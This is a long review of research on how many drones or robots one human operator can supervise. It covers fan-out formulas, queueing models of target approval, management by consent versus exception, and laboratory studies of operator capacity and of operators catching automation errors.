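When a robot works well alone, its operator can spend the free time on other robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used this idea to study how many robots a person could handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, had already proposed fan-out as a measure of this number. The calculation uses neglect time (NT), which is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below a set standard, and interaction time (IT), which is how long she must then attend to it to bring it back to that standard.

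Take a drone that searches well for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The full cycle lasts 300 seconds, so the drone uses a tenth of the operator's time, and ten such drones use all of it. For any pair of times:

share of the operator's time per machine = IT ÷ (NT + IT)

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

With the drone's figures, the formula gives 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10 drones. While one drone works alone for 270 seconds, the operator can attend to nine others for 30 seconds each, and the "plus one" counts the first drone.

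Fan-out links the oversight ratio to how much contact the operator has with each drone. An operator at her limit gives each drone a tenth of her time if she has ten, and a nineteenth if she has 19. A designer could raise the limit from ten to 19 by doubling the neglect time to 540 seconds, which leaves each drone alone for nine minutes at a time, or by halving the interaction time to 15 seconds, which gives the operator half as long to understand what a drone needs.

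The formula also assumes that the drones take turns perfectly, with each one needing help just as the operator finishes with another. Real machines need help at irregular moments. If the ten drones have the same average times but both times vary randomly, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about a minute before the operator reaches a drone. Drones wait because several sometimes need her at once, but she is still idle for about a sixth of the time, when none of them do.

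### Activity time

Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first placed a simulated robot at a random spot in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. This method overestimated neglect time. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave them short tasks because they did not trust them with longer ones. A machine's neglect time therefore depends partly on how much its operator trusts it.

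Olsen and Wood used activity time (AT) instead, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command:

fan-out = AT ÷ IT

Activity time is the neglect time plus any part of the interaction during which the machine is also working. A car moves while its driver steers but can hardly be left alone, so its activity time roughly equals its interaction time and its fan-out is about one. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup but may then run for months. If a machine works throughout the interaction, AT equals NT + IT and the formula matches the earlier one. If it stops during the interaction, AT equals NT, and the fan-out of the drones in the example falls from ten to nine.

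To measure fan-out directly, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. They could not time the interactions, which happen mostly in the operator's head, so they divided activity time by the measured fan-out to get an estimate they called "interaction effort". If the equation was right, this figure should be the same for every robot operated with the same screen and controls.

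In the first set of races, fan-out was 1.46 for robots that simply stopped at obstacles and 5.11 for robots that planned a way round them, but effort was nearly the same, at 3.06 and 2.88, a difference small enough to be chance. The equation worked less well when fan-out was close to one. On a smaller display that forced people to scroll, effort rose by 46 per cent for the simplest robots and by about 25 per cent for the others. People with the simplest robots were almost driving them one at a time, which is a different job from supervising several.

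Fan-out depended as much on the setting as on the robot. When Olsen and Wood reduced the number of obstacles, the fan-out of the planning robots rose from 5.11 to 9.09 with the same controls. An army that measures fan-out on an open test range should therefore expect a lower figure in a town.

Interaction time also depends on the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divided it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Someone with more robots has more to choose between and more to remember, so each added robot can increase the time each of the others takes. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, still describes fan-out in terms of activity and interaction time.

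### Three kinds of waiting

Fan-out in its original form leaves out the time that a machine spends waiting for its operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identified three causes of delay:

- **The interaction itself:** the drone waits while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do.
- **The queue:** the drone waits because the operator is busy with another one.
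- **Lost situation awareness:** the drone waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

They counted the first delay as part of interaction time and added the other two together as wait time (WT):

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds in the queue and another 30 because the operator has not noticed it, the estimate falls from ten drones to 270 ÷ (30 + 60) + 1 = 4.

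Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to data from 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. In the busier of two sessions, including waiting times in the formula lowered predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software that helped the operator. Automating the attack reduced the waiting but did not remove it. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent under management by exception, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed each action within 30 seconds.

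Most of the delay came from problems that people failed to notice, which caused an average wait of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for the interactions and 35 for the queue. Their share of the delay rose from 63 per cent in the quieter session to 72 per cent in the busier one. Faster controls would do little to shorten these waits, because the operator does not know that a drone is in trouble. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the three averages is large.

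The corrected formula counts waiting as though it used up the operator's attention. Four drones with a cycle of 360 seconds take up 120 seconds of interaction per cycle, so she is busy with them for only a third of the time. Cummings and Mitchell justified counting the wait by treating it as time when the interaction should have been happening, and they offered the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of the exact number.

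Wait time also changes with the size of the team. If four drones need help at random, the average wait in the queue is about 11 seconds, not 30. Using 11 seconds in the formula raises the estimate to nearly five drones. Wait times measured with one team size will therefore give the wrong estimate for another. Lost awareness is harder to adjust for, because operators can lose track of events both when they have too much to do and when they are bored.

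### Target approval as a queue

An officer who approves targets handles requests as they arrive rather than attending to each drone in turn. Suppose each drone sends a request every ten minutes on average and he takes 30 seconds to judge it. Each drone then takes up 5 per cent of his time, so 14 drones take up 70 per cent and 20 take up all of it. The share of his time spent on demanding tasks is called his utilisation.

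Twenty drones would be manageable if a request arrived exactly every 30 seconds. Requests that arrive at random sometimes come close together, and the officer needs idle time to clear the backlog. For random arrivals and judgements of fixed length, the average wait before he looks at a request is:

average wait = judgement time × utilisation ÷ (2 × (1 − utilisation))

| Drones | Utilisation | Average wait |
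|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 14 | 70% | 35 seconds |
| 16 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 18 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 drones to 14 adds 20 seconds to the average wait, while going from 18 to 19 adds two and a half minutes. These waits can double if many judgements are short and a few are long.

According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies found that operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. This limit comes from observing people, since the queueing model has no threshold at 70 per cent. A person's speed also changes with tiredness and alertness. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) reviews models in which the server's pace depends on how busy it has recently been. *Maximally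 Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) presents one of these models, with a rule for when to release the next task to the operator. The paper proves that this rule keeps the queue stable at the highest arrival rate any rule could handle.

Even when a supervisor's average workload is low, requests can also arrive together and have to wait. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots manual tasks, estimated that one person helping ten robots would be busy 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warned that these averages do not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long they wait. Likewise, if a convoy passes three drones at once, the third request waits a minute, even if the officer has been idle for the past hour.

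A long wait under management by consent may let the target escape and leaves the officer judging an out-of-date picture. Under management by exception, it can use up the time he has to veto an attack. Suppose he has 30 seconds to veto each attack and needs all 30 to judge it, so he can finish only the requests that arrive while he is free. If he ignores the rest, 41 per cent of attacks go ahead without a completed judgement when he supervises 14 drones, and 20 per cent when he supervises five. He is idle for more than half the time in both cases, so measuring his utilisation would not reveal the problem.

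### Cutting the time for each judgement

An officer with too many requests can work faster. To stay at 70 per cent utilisation with 42 drones instead of 14, he would have to judge each request in ten seconds. The average wait would then fall to about 12 seconds. This would count as a success in models that measure only time.

Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, added accuracy to the model. They assumed that the chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve over time, so a person is rarely right before a critical time and usually right soon after it. In one of their examples, an operator has 30 seconds for ten decisions. If she spends three seconds on each, their curve implies that she gets about 1.2 right. The best policy is to drop six and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which yields about 3.7 correct decisions.

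This supports dropping some requests rather than rushing all of them, but the conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. If accuracy rose fastest at the start and then levelled off, the same mathematics would support giving every decision equal time. The model also gives credit for correct decisions but subtracts nothing for wrong ones, and it ignores what happens to the dropped tasks. Under management by exception, each dropped request would lead to an attack that nobody had judged.

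A later model describes how the errors might arise. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, drew on a psychological theory in which evidence for one of two answers builds up over time, mixed with random noise. A person starts with a leaning towards the answer that seemed likelier beforehand. At the deadline, the person gives whichever answer is ahead. For an officer who leans towards approval, the chance of wrongly approving an object that is not a launcher after *t* seconds is:

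1 − Φ((μ*t* − x₀) ÷ (σ√*t*))

Here μ is how fast evidence builds up, σ is the amount of noise, x₀ is the initial leaning, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose that an officer with no leaning would be right 95 per cent of the time after 30 seconds (μ = 0.3 and σ = 1). Suppose also that nine in ten requests concern real launchers, and that he knows this and leans accordingly (x₀ is about 3.7). If he stays at 70 per cent utilisation by cutting the time for each request, the model gives these results:

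| Drones | Time per request | Launchers he approves | Other objects he wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30 seconds | 99% | 16% |
| 28 | 15 seconds | 98% | 41% |
| 42 | 10 seconds | 98% | 58% |
| 84 | 5 seconds | 99% | 83% |

Nearly all the added errors are wrongful approvals. With little time to examine each request, the officer relies on the software's record and approves almost everything. His overall accuracy falls only from 97 to 91 per cent, because most requests should be approved. A commander who checks only that figure could miss that the officer has almost stopped catching the software's mistakes.

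The inputs are invented, and real officers may behave differently. In the model, the officer's leaning matches the software's record and gives him the most correct answers possible in the time, so he is not being careless. But overall accuracy gives equal weight to missing a launcher and wrongly destroying a tractor. If he considers destroying a tractor far worse, he can require stronger evidence before approving, but he will then miss more launchers, especially when time is short.

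Operators can also keep up by changing the order in which they handle requests. Queueing theory shows that a person completes the most jobs by taking the shortest first. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, tested a display that directed operators to failed robots in this order, but the benefit was smaller than the theory predicted. Shortest-first would also be a poor rule for approving targets. Doubtful targets take the longest to judge, so they would wait the longest, and under management by exception they would be the most likely to be attacked before anyone had looked at them.

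### Orders to one machine and orders to a group

The fan-out limit exists because each extra machine needs its own share of attention, which is not true of every kind of order. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, sorted tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*. They borrowed the notation that computer scientists use for the running time of programs:

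| Growth in effort | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | O(1) | Marking an area on a map for the whole group to search |
| In proportion to the number of robots | O(n) | Setting each aircraft's route, or approving targets |
| Faster than the number of robots | O(>n) | Adjusting several routes so that the aircraft attack together |

The operator's effort grows fastest when the machines' actions depend on one another. If two robots push a box and one pushes its corner too far, the operator must correct the other, and then the first needs attention again. If one aircraft in a joint attack runs late, the operator may have to change the timing of all the others.

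Giving one order to a group avoids the fan-out limit because the time it takes is spread across all the machines. A commander who spends 60 seconds marking a new search area every ten minutes uses 10 per cent of her time, whether she has four drones or 400. Her interaction time per drone is 15 seconds with four drones and 0.15 seconds with 400. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military swarm system, makes the same argument for giving one tactical command to many robots. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator writes a single sentence asking for a search, and software divides the work among several drones.

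A supervisor's total effort can vary even when the effort of giving orders stays constant. In a swarm trial that *GURU* mentions, one person supervised 100 robots, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

The number of drones is limited again if the commander must also approve targets. If each drone sends her a request every ten minutes and she spends 30 seconds on each one, she uses 10 per cent of her time on the search area and 5 per cent on each drone. She reaches 70 per cent with 12 drones. To stay at 70 per cent with 100 drones, she could spend only 3.6 seconds on each request. One person can therefore direct a very large force by giving goals to the group, but cannot judge each of its targets.

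This calculation assumes that doubling the number of drones doubles the number of requests, which may not happen. For example, 50 drones might search the same square and pool their reports, so that the commander sees each object once. If the square contains eight launchers and 20 tractors that the software mistakes for launchers, she receives 28 requests, which take 14 minutes at 30 seconds each. Another 50 drones might find the objects sooner and bring the requests closer together, but the total would still be 28. In that case, better recognition software could save her more time than using fewer drones.

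A group order also leaves more decisions to the people who wrote the software. Sycara and Lewis pointed out that designers largely fix the goals and behaviour of a self-coordinating swarm in advance, so it is hard to direct once it is running, except with simple orders such as moving to a new area. This limited control is part of the reason the commander's effort stays constant.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

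The fan-out formula applies to similar machines that work independently and receive attention one at a time. It is easy to extend to mixed fleets by adding up the share of an operator's time that each machine needs. For example, five drones that each need 10 per cent and two boats that each need 25 per cent would take all of her time. Machines that depend on each other are harder to model, because the loss of one drone may create work for all the others at once.

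The fixed standard of performance is also artificial. Sycara and Lewis noted that operators may give a robot extra attention when they have time and let its performance deteriorate further when they are busy. In the studies they cited, performance per robot fell gradually as teams grew rather than collapsing at the fan-out limit. A single maximum can therefore suggest a sharper boundary than exists, and its value depends on how much deterioration the person calculating it will accept.

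Neglect time can also change with team size. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, found that people with only a few robots corrected them constantly, which made the robots seem to need more attention than they did. In their simulation, teams did best with four to six robots, but none of four methods for predicting fan-out consistently gave that range. The formula that includes wait times gave steadier estimates than the original formula, but they were too low.

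Such results led Crandall, Cummings and Nehme to replace the averages with a simulation in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. They called neglect time and interaction time "not rich enough" to describe many aspects of a vehicle's behaviour. Their model draws on records of how each vehicle's condition changes with and without attention, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one they pick. It predicts more about the team, but it still covers only similar vehicles working independently.

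Models of timing cannot show whether a decision to kill was a good one. A search robot meets its standard by covering ground or reaching its goal, and an approval queue keeps moving whether the officer examines each picture or accepts them all. In the mission against air defences, predicted capacity fell least under management by exception when Cummings and Mitchell added the waits. A fuller report on that experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), found that this arrangement also gave the best results on several measures, but that drones under it destroyed more friendly targets.

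## Laboratory experiments on the number of vehicles per operator

Experimenters can test a predicted limit by giving operators different numbers of simulated vehicles and recording the number at which performance drops. They usually measure output, such as objects found or ground covered. A few also pause the simulation and ask operators what they know. The two measures can give different results, because an operator can keep a large fleet productive while knowing little about any one machine in it.

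### Redirecting missiles in flight

Operators can redirect the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile to a different target in flight, which they could not do with early versions of the Tomahawk. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how many of these missiles one person could manage. Forty-two Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, which flew and navigated by themselves. When a target needed another missile, the operator chose which one to redirect.

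In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, people coped with 12 missiles but did significantly worse with 16. The researchers associated the drop with utilisation above about 70 per cent, and their experiment is one of the observations behind the rule of thumb that operators perform worse above that level.

Two later reviews give different limits. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) puts the limit at 12 missiles, while *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) puts it at 16. For air traffic controllers, the first review gives 11 aircraft and the second gives 17. The first seems to report the largest number that people managed well, and the second the number at which they got worse. Since nobody supervised 13, 14 or 15 missiles, the true limit for missiles could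 be anywhere from 12 to 15.

According to Chen and colleagues, operators who were short of time also lowered their standards to keep up, often redirecting a missile that was good enough for the job when a better one was available. A count of completed redirections would not measure this drop in quality.

As Cummings explained in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, operators supervising the missiles also had to answer questions that the experimenters sent through a chat window like those on Navy ships, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a given time. The experimenters used the speed of the replies to measure spare attention and their accuracy to measure awareness of the situation. Replies indicated a higher workload as the number of missiles rose. The 2007 article reported poorer awareness with 16 missiles, but an earlier analysis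 found no significant difference in awareness between levels of workload, and Cummings suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough.

The experimenters had repeatedly told participants that answering chat messages was their lowest priority. Many still answered every question before they dealt with an urgent redirection, and those who did tended to get lower overall scores (correlation −0.29). The habit accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, and Cummings described the analysis as exploratory. The result suggests, however, that the number of missiles one person can supervise depends partly on how many messages arrive at the same time.

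Twelve is a high number because each missile needs little from its operator. It flies one way at high speed, with little time or fuel for anything except a change of target. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier experiments and found that people managed only one or two drones if they had to handle much of the navigation or the sensors themselves. The number rose to four or five when software helped with navigation and proposed actions for approval, and to between eight and 12 when the vehicles did nearly everything except choose their own goals.

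### Simulated search teams

Vehicles that need more help have a lower limit. Crandall and colleagues built a simulator in which one person sent vehicles into a maze, helped them pick up objects and had to get them out before an eight-minute mission ended. Sixty-four people took part in a study that also compared several versions of the software. Each person tried to maximise a simple score:

score = objects collected − vehicles left in the maze

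With the basic software, the average number of objects collected peaked at about six vehicles, but the number of vehicles lost kept rising as teams grew from two to eight, so scores were best with four to six. Crandall and Cummings had found the same range in an earlier study, so the result has been repeated, but by the same researchers with the same simulator.

Operators with eight vehicles could have left two parked outside the maze, so the extra vehicles need not have done any harm. Some did this, but on average operators with eight sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. In the last minute, operators rushed to set new routes as they realised that they had too many vehicles inside, often too late to save them. This is a warning for any force that expects operators to say when they have too many machines, because these operators often did not notice until the mission was nearly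 over.

The best team size also depends on the scoring rule. Losing a vehicle lowered the score by as much as missing one object. If the penalty for losing a vehicle had been ten times as large, the best team would probably have been smaller, because larger teams lost more vehicles. There was no penalty for picking up the wrong object, so the score cannot be used to tell whether people with larger teams misidentify objects more often.

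### Experienced drone operators

Most experiments use volunteers who learned the system that day. For *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues recruited people with years of experience, nearly all of it on military drones, and put them in a simulated control room. They tested different parts of the job separately, and the results show how much the number of vehicles one person can handle depends on which part that person is doing.

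The first part was checking whether the drones were working properly. Five operators began with five drones each and compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and the operators said they could not imagine adding a sixth drone. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked abnormal readings. A check now took two minutes, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, and the results were just as good with ten drones. After the researchers simplified the displays further, operators managed 15 to 17 drones. With one of these displays, they said they felt they were losing control when the seventeenth drone arrived.

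The researchers next added graphs that showed how each reading had changed over time. Operators had previously needed an average of 13 minutes to find the cause of a fault, but with the graphs they found it in under five minutes in 95 per cent of cases. However, the number of drones they could supervise fell to ten because they spent more time investigating faults.

These figures come from the same five people, who used each new display at least a month after the previous one. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to practice.

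Pointing cameras was much harder. Ten operators tracked a car through a simulated city with one drone and with two, some starting with one and others with two. When they had two, the operator steered one camera and the other drone positioned itself to match. Operators kept a lock on the car for 42 per cent of the time with two drones and 31 per cent with one. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up without being told to.

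The same ten people then received three drones and three jobs: guarding a building, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Each session lasted four minutes and contained eight events. Seven of the ten gave up before the end, and the other three completed the sessions with some success. Unlike in the earlier test, the operators had a third drone and had to follow unrelated events in different places, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

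A test with ground vehicles shows more clearly that the operator's task can matter more than the number of vehicles. Three experienced robot operators each drove one vehicle along a border fence while looking for dangers on it. They missed 5 per cent of the dangers and took nine seconds to identify the others. When the same people watched the cameras of five vehicles without driving, they missed 3 per cent and took four and a half seconds. Porat and colleagues attributed the difference to having to switch between two kinds of task. With only three people, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the times differed by a factor of two.

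### Several people sharing one fleet

Armed forces could also give a fleet to a team. Porat and colleagues asked operators to watch a building through several drones and report every vehicle that entered or left. They compared teams with one person per drone to single operators who ran all the drones. Some single operators had extra tools, such as a command that made a camera revisit a list of places.

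| Arrangement | Missed exits | Missed entrances | Vehicles reported more than once | Time to settle into the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones, two people | 2% | 3% | 15% | 10 minutes |
| Two drones, one person | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6 minutes |
| Two drones, one person with tools | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2 minutes |
| Three drones, three people | 1% | 1% | 25% | 13 minutes |
| Three drones, one person with tools | 3% | 3% | 8% | 3.5 minutes |

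With two drones, adding a second person made almost no difference to how many vehicles the operators missed, but it tripled the share of duplicate reports. With three drones, the two-person team missed fewer vehicles than the single operator, even without extra tools, but a quarter of the vehicles appeared in more than one report. In an armed mission, a commander might mistake a duplicate report for a second target or for independent confirmation of the first.

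With four drones, some single operators felt lost and ignored the fourth drone. Teams of four talked constantly and produced many duplicate reports. Porat and colleagues could not analyse the four-drone tests properly, and only five to eight people took part in each of the larger comparisons, so the percentages are rough.

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied a larger group of 48 beginners. Sixteen worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, most of them married couples. The participants searched buildings for bombs with six simulated robots, and half of the groups had another eight robots that swept the ground for mines. Partners saw the same map and could type messages to each other, but nobody assigned them roles.

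After 20 minutes, people working alone with all 14 robots had found an average of 28 mines. Pairs had found 30.5, so the second person added very little. Whetten and colleagues pointed out that the easy mines were near the doors, and that the rest were harder to find however many people were looking. The pairs had more attention to spare. Each partner answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and reported less mental effort and time pressure.

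Each person in a pair actively operated more than a third fewer robots than someone working alone. The pairs were less efficient by this measure, but it does not count the benefit of having someone free to answer the commander or deal with an emergency. The experiment showed that pairs had attention to spare, but it did not include a sudden emergency to test how well they would use it.

Pairs that divided the work found more mines. In the average pair, one partner found about 26 and the other about four. The correlation between specialisation and the number of mines found was 0.89, but this may exaggerate the benefit. The researchers measured specialisation by the difference in how many mine-sweepers each partner ran, so a pair that hardly used them would have scored low on specialisation and found few mines.

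Partners could also give a robot contradictory orders, and the robot obeyed whichever came last. This wastes a little time when a search robot changes direction twice, but if armed drones followed the same rule, a partner who had not seen an order to hold fire could override it a second later. A shared fleet therefore needs a rule about who has authority over each machine, as well as enough people.

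### Recent work on large fleets

The designers of *FleetScape*, the mixed-reality display for drone fleets, tested it in 2026 with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in seven-minute missions to inspect buildings in a city centre. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. Pilots also rated their workload from 1 to 10. The whole-fleet figures below are the average per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

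| Drones | Inspection points covered per drone | Points covered by the whole fleet | Awareness of the drones' status (maximum 1) | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 | 0.86 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 | 0.61 | 6.3 |

The largest fleet, 15 drones, covered the most ground, but five would be the better choice for a commander who wanted the pilot to know which drones were in trouble. The researchers concluded that pilots could supervise five to ten drones while maintaining awareness, but almost all of the drop in the status score occurred between five and ten. The experiment had only six participants, too few to settle whether pilots can maintain awareness with ten drones.

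Output per drone may have fallen beyond ten drones because of a shortage of work rather than the pilots' performance. The buildings had only 532 inspection points, and the 15 drones covered about nine-tenths of them, so each drone had less left to do.

The pilots also took control of individual drones and improved the inspection plan when the fleet was small, but with 15 drones they mostly left them alone and responded to alerts. One licensed pilot said that he would be comfortable with five, that ten would be "pushing it", and that he would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

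NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology studied the same problem for civilian aircraft. Aerospace America reported that the researchers flew five drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one, and then ran simulations in which people supervised several. They also showed operators still pictures of a display with ten aircraft. The operators said monitoring ten would greatly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

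An aviation consultant who saw the presentation took it as the first practical indication that one person should not supervise more than four aircraft. The evidence for such a firm limit is thin, because the operators gave their opinion of a picture and did not try to supervise ten moving aircraft. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, told Aerospace America that the number depends on the operator's tasks and may differ between small drones and air taxis.

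### Why there is no single ideal ratio

A working group on these ratios, run by the research company Aptima for NASA, started by looking for the ideal number of operators for a given number of aircraft. The Urban Air Mobility News article *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* reported on the group's July 2025 meeting. Samantha Emerson, who leads the work at Aptima, said the ratio also depends on how busy the surrounding airspace is, the size of the area the operator monitors and the operator's role. Research presented to the group found that, for one set of operations, communication affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. This fits the Tomahawk experiment, in which many operators prioritized the chat window.

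Workload also changes during a flight. An operator may manage eight drones on a long cruise but need to hand some to a colleague when several land at once or one breaks down. The working group is therefore developing simulations of how and when people have to intervene. Fleet operators could run these simulations thousands of times before asking regulators for approval.

The best number of drones per operator depends on how a commander defines success, even when the drones and the mission are the same. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues described a simulation of combat drones in which performance fell sharply beyond about five per operator. But when the researchers accounted for fuel use, missed targets and delays, the best number was between two and four.

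The agreement between laboratories is also weaker than it appears. In the comparison by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, three groups arrived at four or five drones per operator when software helped with navigation and people approved its proposals. One of those experiments gave nobody more than four drones, so the limit may have been higher. The estimate of five came from a model. Only the third group tried four, six and eight drones before settling on four. The reviewers also noted that researchers had mostly relied on expert observers to decide whether control was "effective", so the word may have meant different things in different laboratories.

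The general pattern is much better supported than any particular number. Several groups, using different tasks, found that people can handle more vehicles when each one needs less from them, and that adding vehicles eventually worsens performance or awareness. The limit of 12 to 16 missiles comes from one fairly large experiment, and the figure of 15 to 17 drones comes from five people doing one part of the job.

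Like the mathematical models, laboratory limits are more useful for rejecting a plan than for approving one. If seven out of ten experienced operators give up on three drones in a quiet room, an army should not expect them to do better under fire with the same equipment and jobs. Success in the laboratory is weaker evidence, because the operators are rested and safe, and know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Crews in service who train for months on a system may outperform beginners with half an hour of practice, but they would still have to deal with fear, fatigue and an enemy trying to deceive them.

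### Too little work

Operators with too few machines can get bored and lose track of events, so giving each operator fewer machines does not always improve supervision. Chen and colleagues warned that if a machine makes every decision, its supervisor's job becomes a test of vigilance, which people often fail. Airline pilots face the same difficulty. In 2009 the crew of a highly automated airliner flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis, their destination.

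The experimental evidence of harm from too little work is less consistent than the evidence on overload. The two-person teams in Porat and colleagues' experiment described their work as calm to the point of boredom, but they missed no more than the single operators. Researchers at MIT gave people long missions with several uncrewed vehicles and very little to do, and found that performance did not necessarily suffer. People tended to keep themselves busier than the mission required. Those with poor vigilance did worse, but some distraction did no harm if people managed it well.

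Boredom takes time to develop, and most of the experiments that varied the number of vehicles used sessions of three to 20 minutes. They can show what happens when too many requests arrive at once, but not how carefully an officer would judge the first request of the day after watching a quiet screen for nine hours.

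## Laboratory experiments on which decisions the person keeps

An operator with four drones can fire every weapon herself, approve the software's proposals, veto them, or give an order and leave the steps to the machines. Researchers have compared these arrangements while keeping the number of vehicles the same or nearly the same. Several also made the software give wrong advice and recorded whether operators caught it, which is closer to measuring control than recording how much ground a fleet covers.

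### Manual control, consent and exception

In 2002 Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had people supervise one, two or four simulated drones on preprogrammed routes. According to McCarley and Wickens's *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, the operators had to find three enemy targets and one friendly one while avoiding enemy fire and dealing with events as they came up. Some operators had no help from software, some approved its proposals (consent), and some could only veto them (exception). The software was right either every time or 95 per cent of the time.

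| | Manual control | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy targets destroyed per missile fired | Lower | Highest | Lower, and similar to manual control |
| False alarms from the software | No software advice | Caught more often | Caught less often |
| Operators' own rating of their awareness | Lower | Highest | Lower, especially when the software made mistakes |
| Workload when the software made mistakes | Highest | In between | Lowest |

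Operators with more drones felt less aware of the situation and trusted the automation less. Those working manually also handled events less well. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, adds that trust improved when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

The awareness ratings are weak evidence by themselves, because a person can feel well informed and be wrong. The false-alarm results are better evidence, because they measure whether operators caught the software's mistakes. They also favour requiring consent, since operators who had to approve each action caught more of these mistakes than operators who could only veto. The operators who had to approve each action also worked harder.

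### How many seconds the operator has

Ruff and Draper, working with Gloria Calhoun and others, compared consent and exception again two years later and found no consistent difference. This time people supervised two or four drones, and software proposed how to respond to images of possible targets and how to change the drones' routes. Under exception, the software acted by itself after 40 seconds for an image and 15 seconds for a route.

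McCarley and Wickens suggest that the deadlines may have been too long to matter. Operators often carried out the software's recommendation themselves before time ran out, almost as if the software could not act without their consent. They did so more often with two drones than with four.

In a second experiment, each participant supervised four drones, and the researchers shortened some deadlines to 15 seconds for an image and 10 for a route. Under exception, where the software acted unless the person vetoed it, people with the shorter deadlines reported a higher workload and did worse on both tasks, and the software acted by itself more often. Under consent, workload ratings hardly changed. People worked fastest under exception with short deadlines, so the deadline probably affected the decisions they made as well as those they missed.

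A rule that allows management by exception therefore permits very different arrangements unless it also specifies the deadline and the number of machines. An operator with two drones and a 40-second deadline may still make many of the decisions, but the software makes more of them when she has four drones and 15 seconds, even though her formal power to stop an attack is the same.

### When advice made things worse

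The 12-person experiment on attacking air defences, which supplied the waiting times for the corrected fan-out formula, seems to contradict the 2002 result. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell compared four versions of the software. The first listed the schedule as text, and the second drew it as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. The fourth used management by exception for arming and firing weapons.

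When there were many unexpected events, the people who received suggestions scored significantly worse than everyone else. They kept asking headquarters to postpone strikes to make their schedules less crowded, and these requests added to their work. They also treated a busy period predicted for 15 minutes ahead as if it were as certain as one five minutes ahead.

The software did different jobs in the two experiments, although Cummings and Mitchell presented this result as the opposite of Ruff's finding about consent. Ruff's software carried out an action once the operator approved it, while the MIT software gave advice about the schedule and left the operator to arm and fire every weapon. The MIT software's poor results show that forecasts can distract a busy person, but they provide little evidence on whether approving strikes is better than vetoing them.

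The experiment's evidence on wrong targets is more relevant. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target and announced this in the chat window. Operators destroyed seven of these targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones. The plan gave each person about three chances to make this error in a busy session and two in a quiet one, which gives error rates of roughly 19 and 4 per cent.

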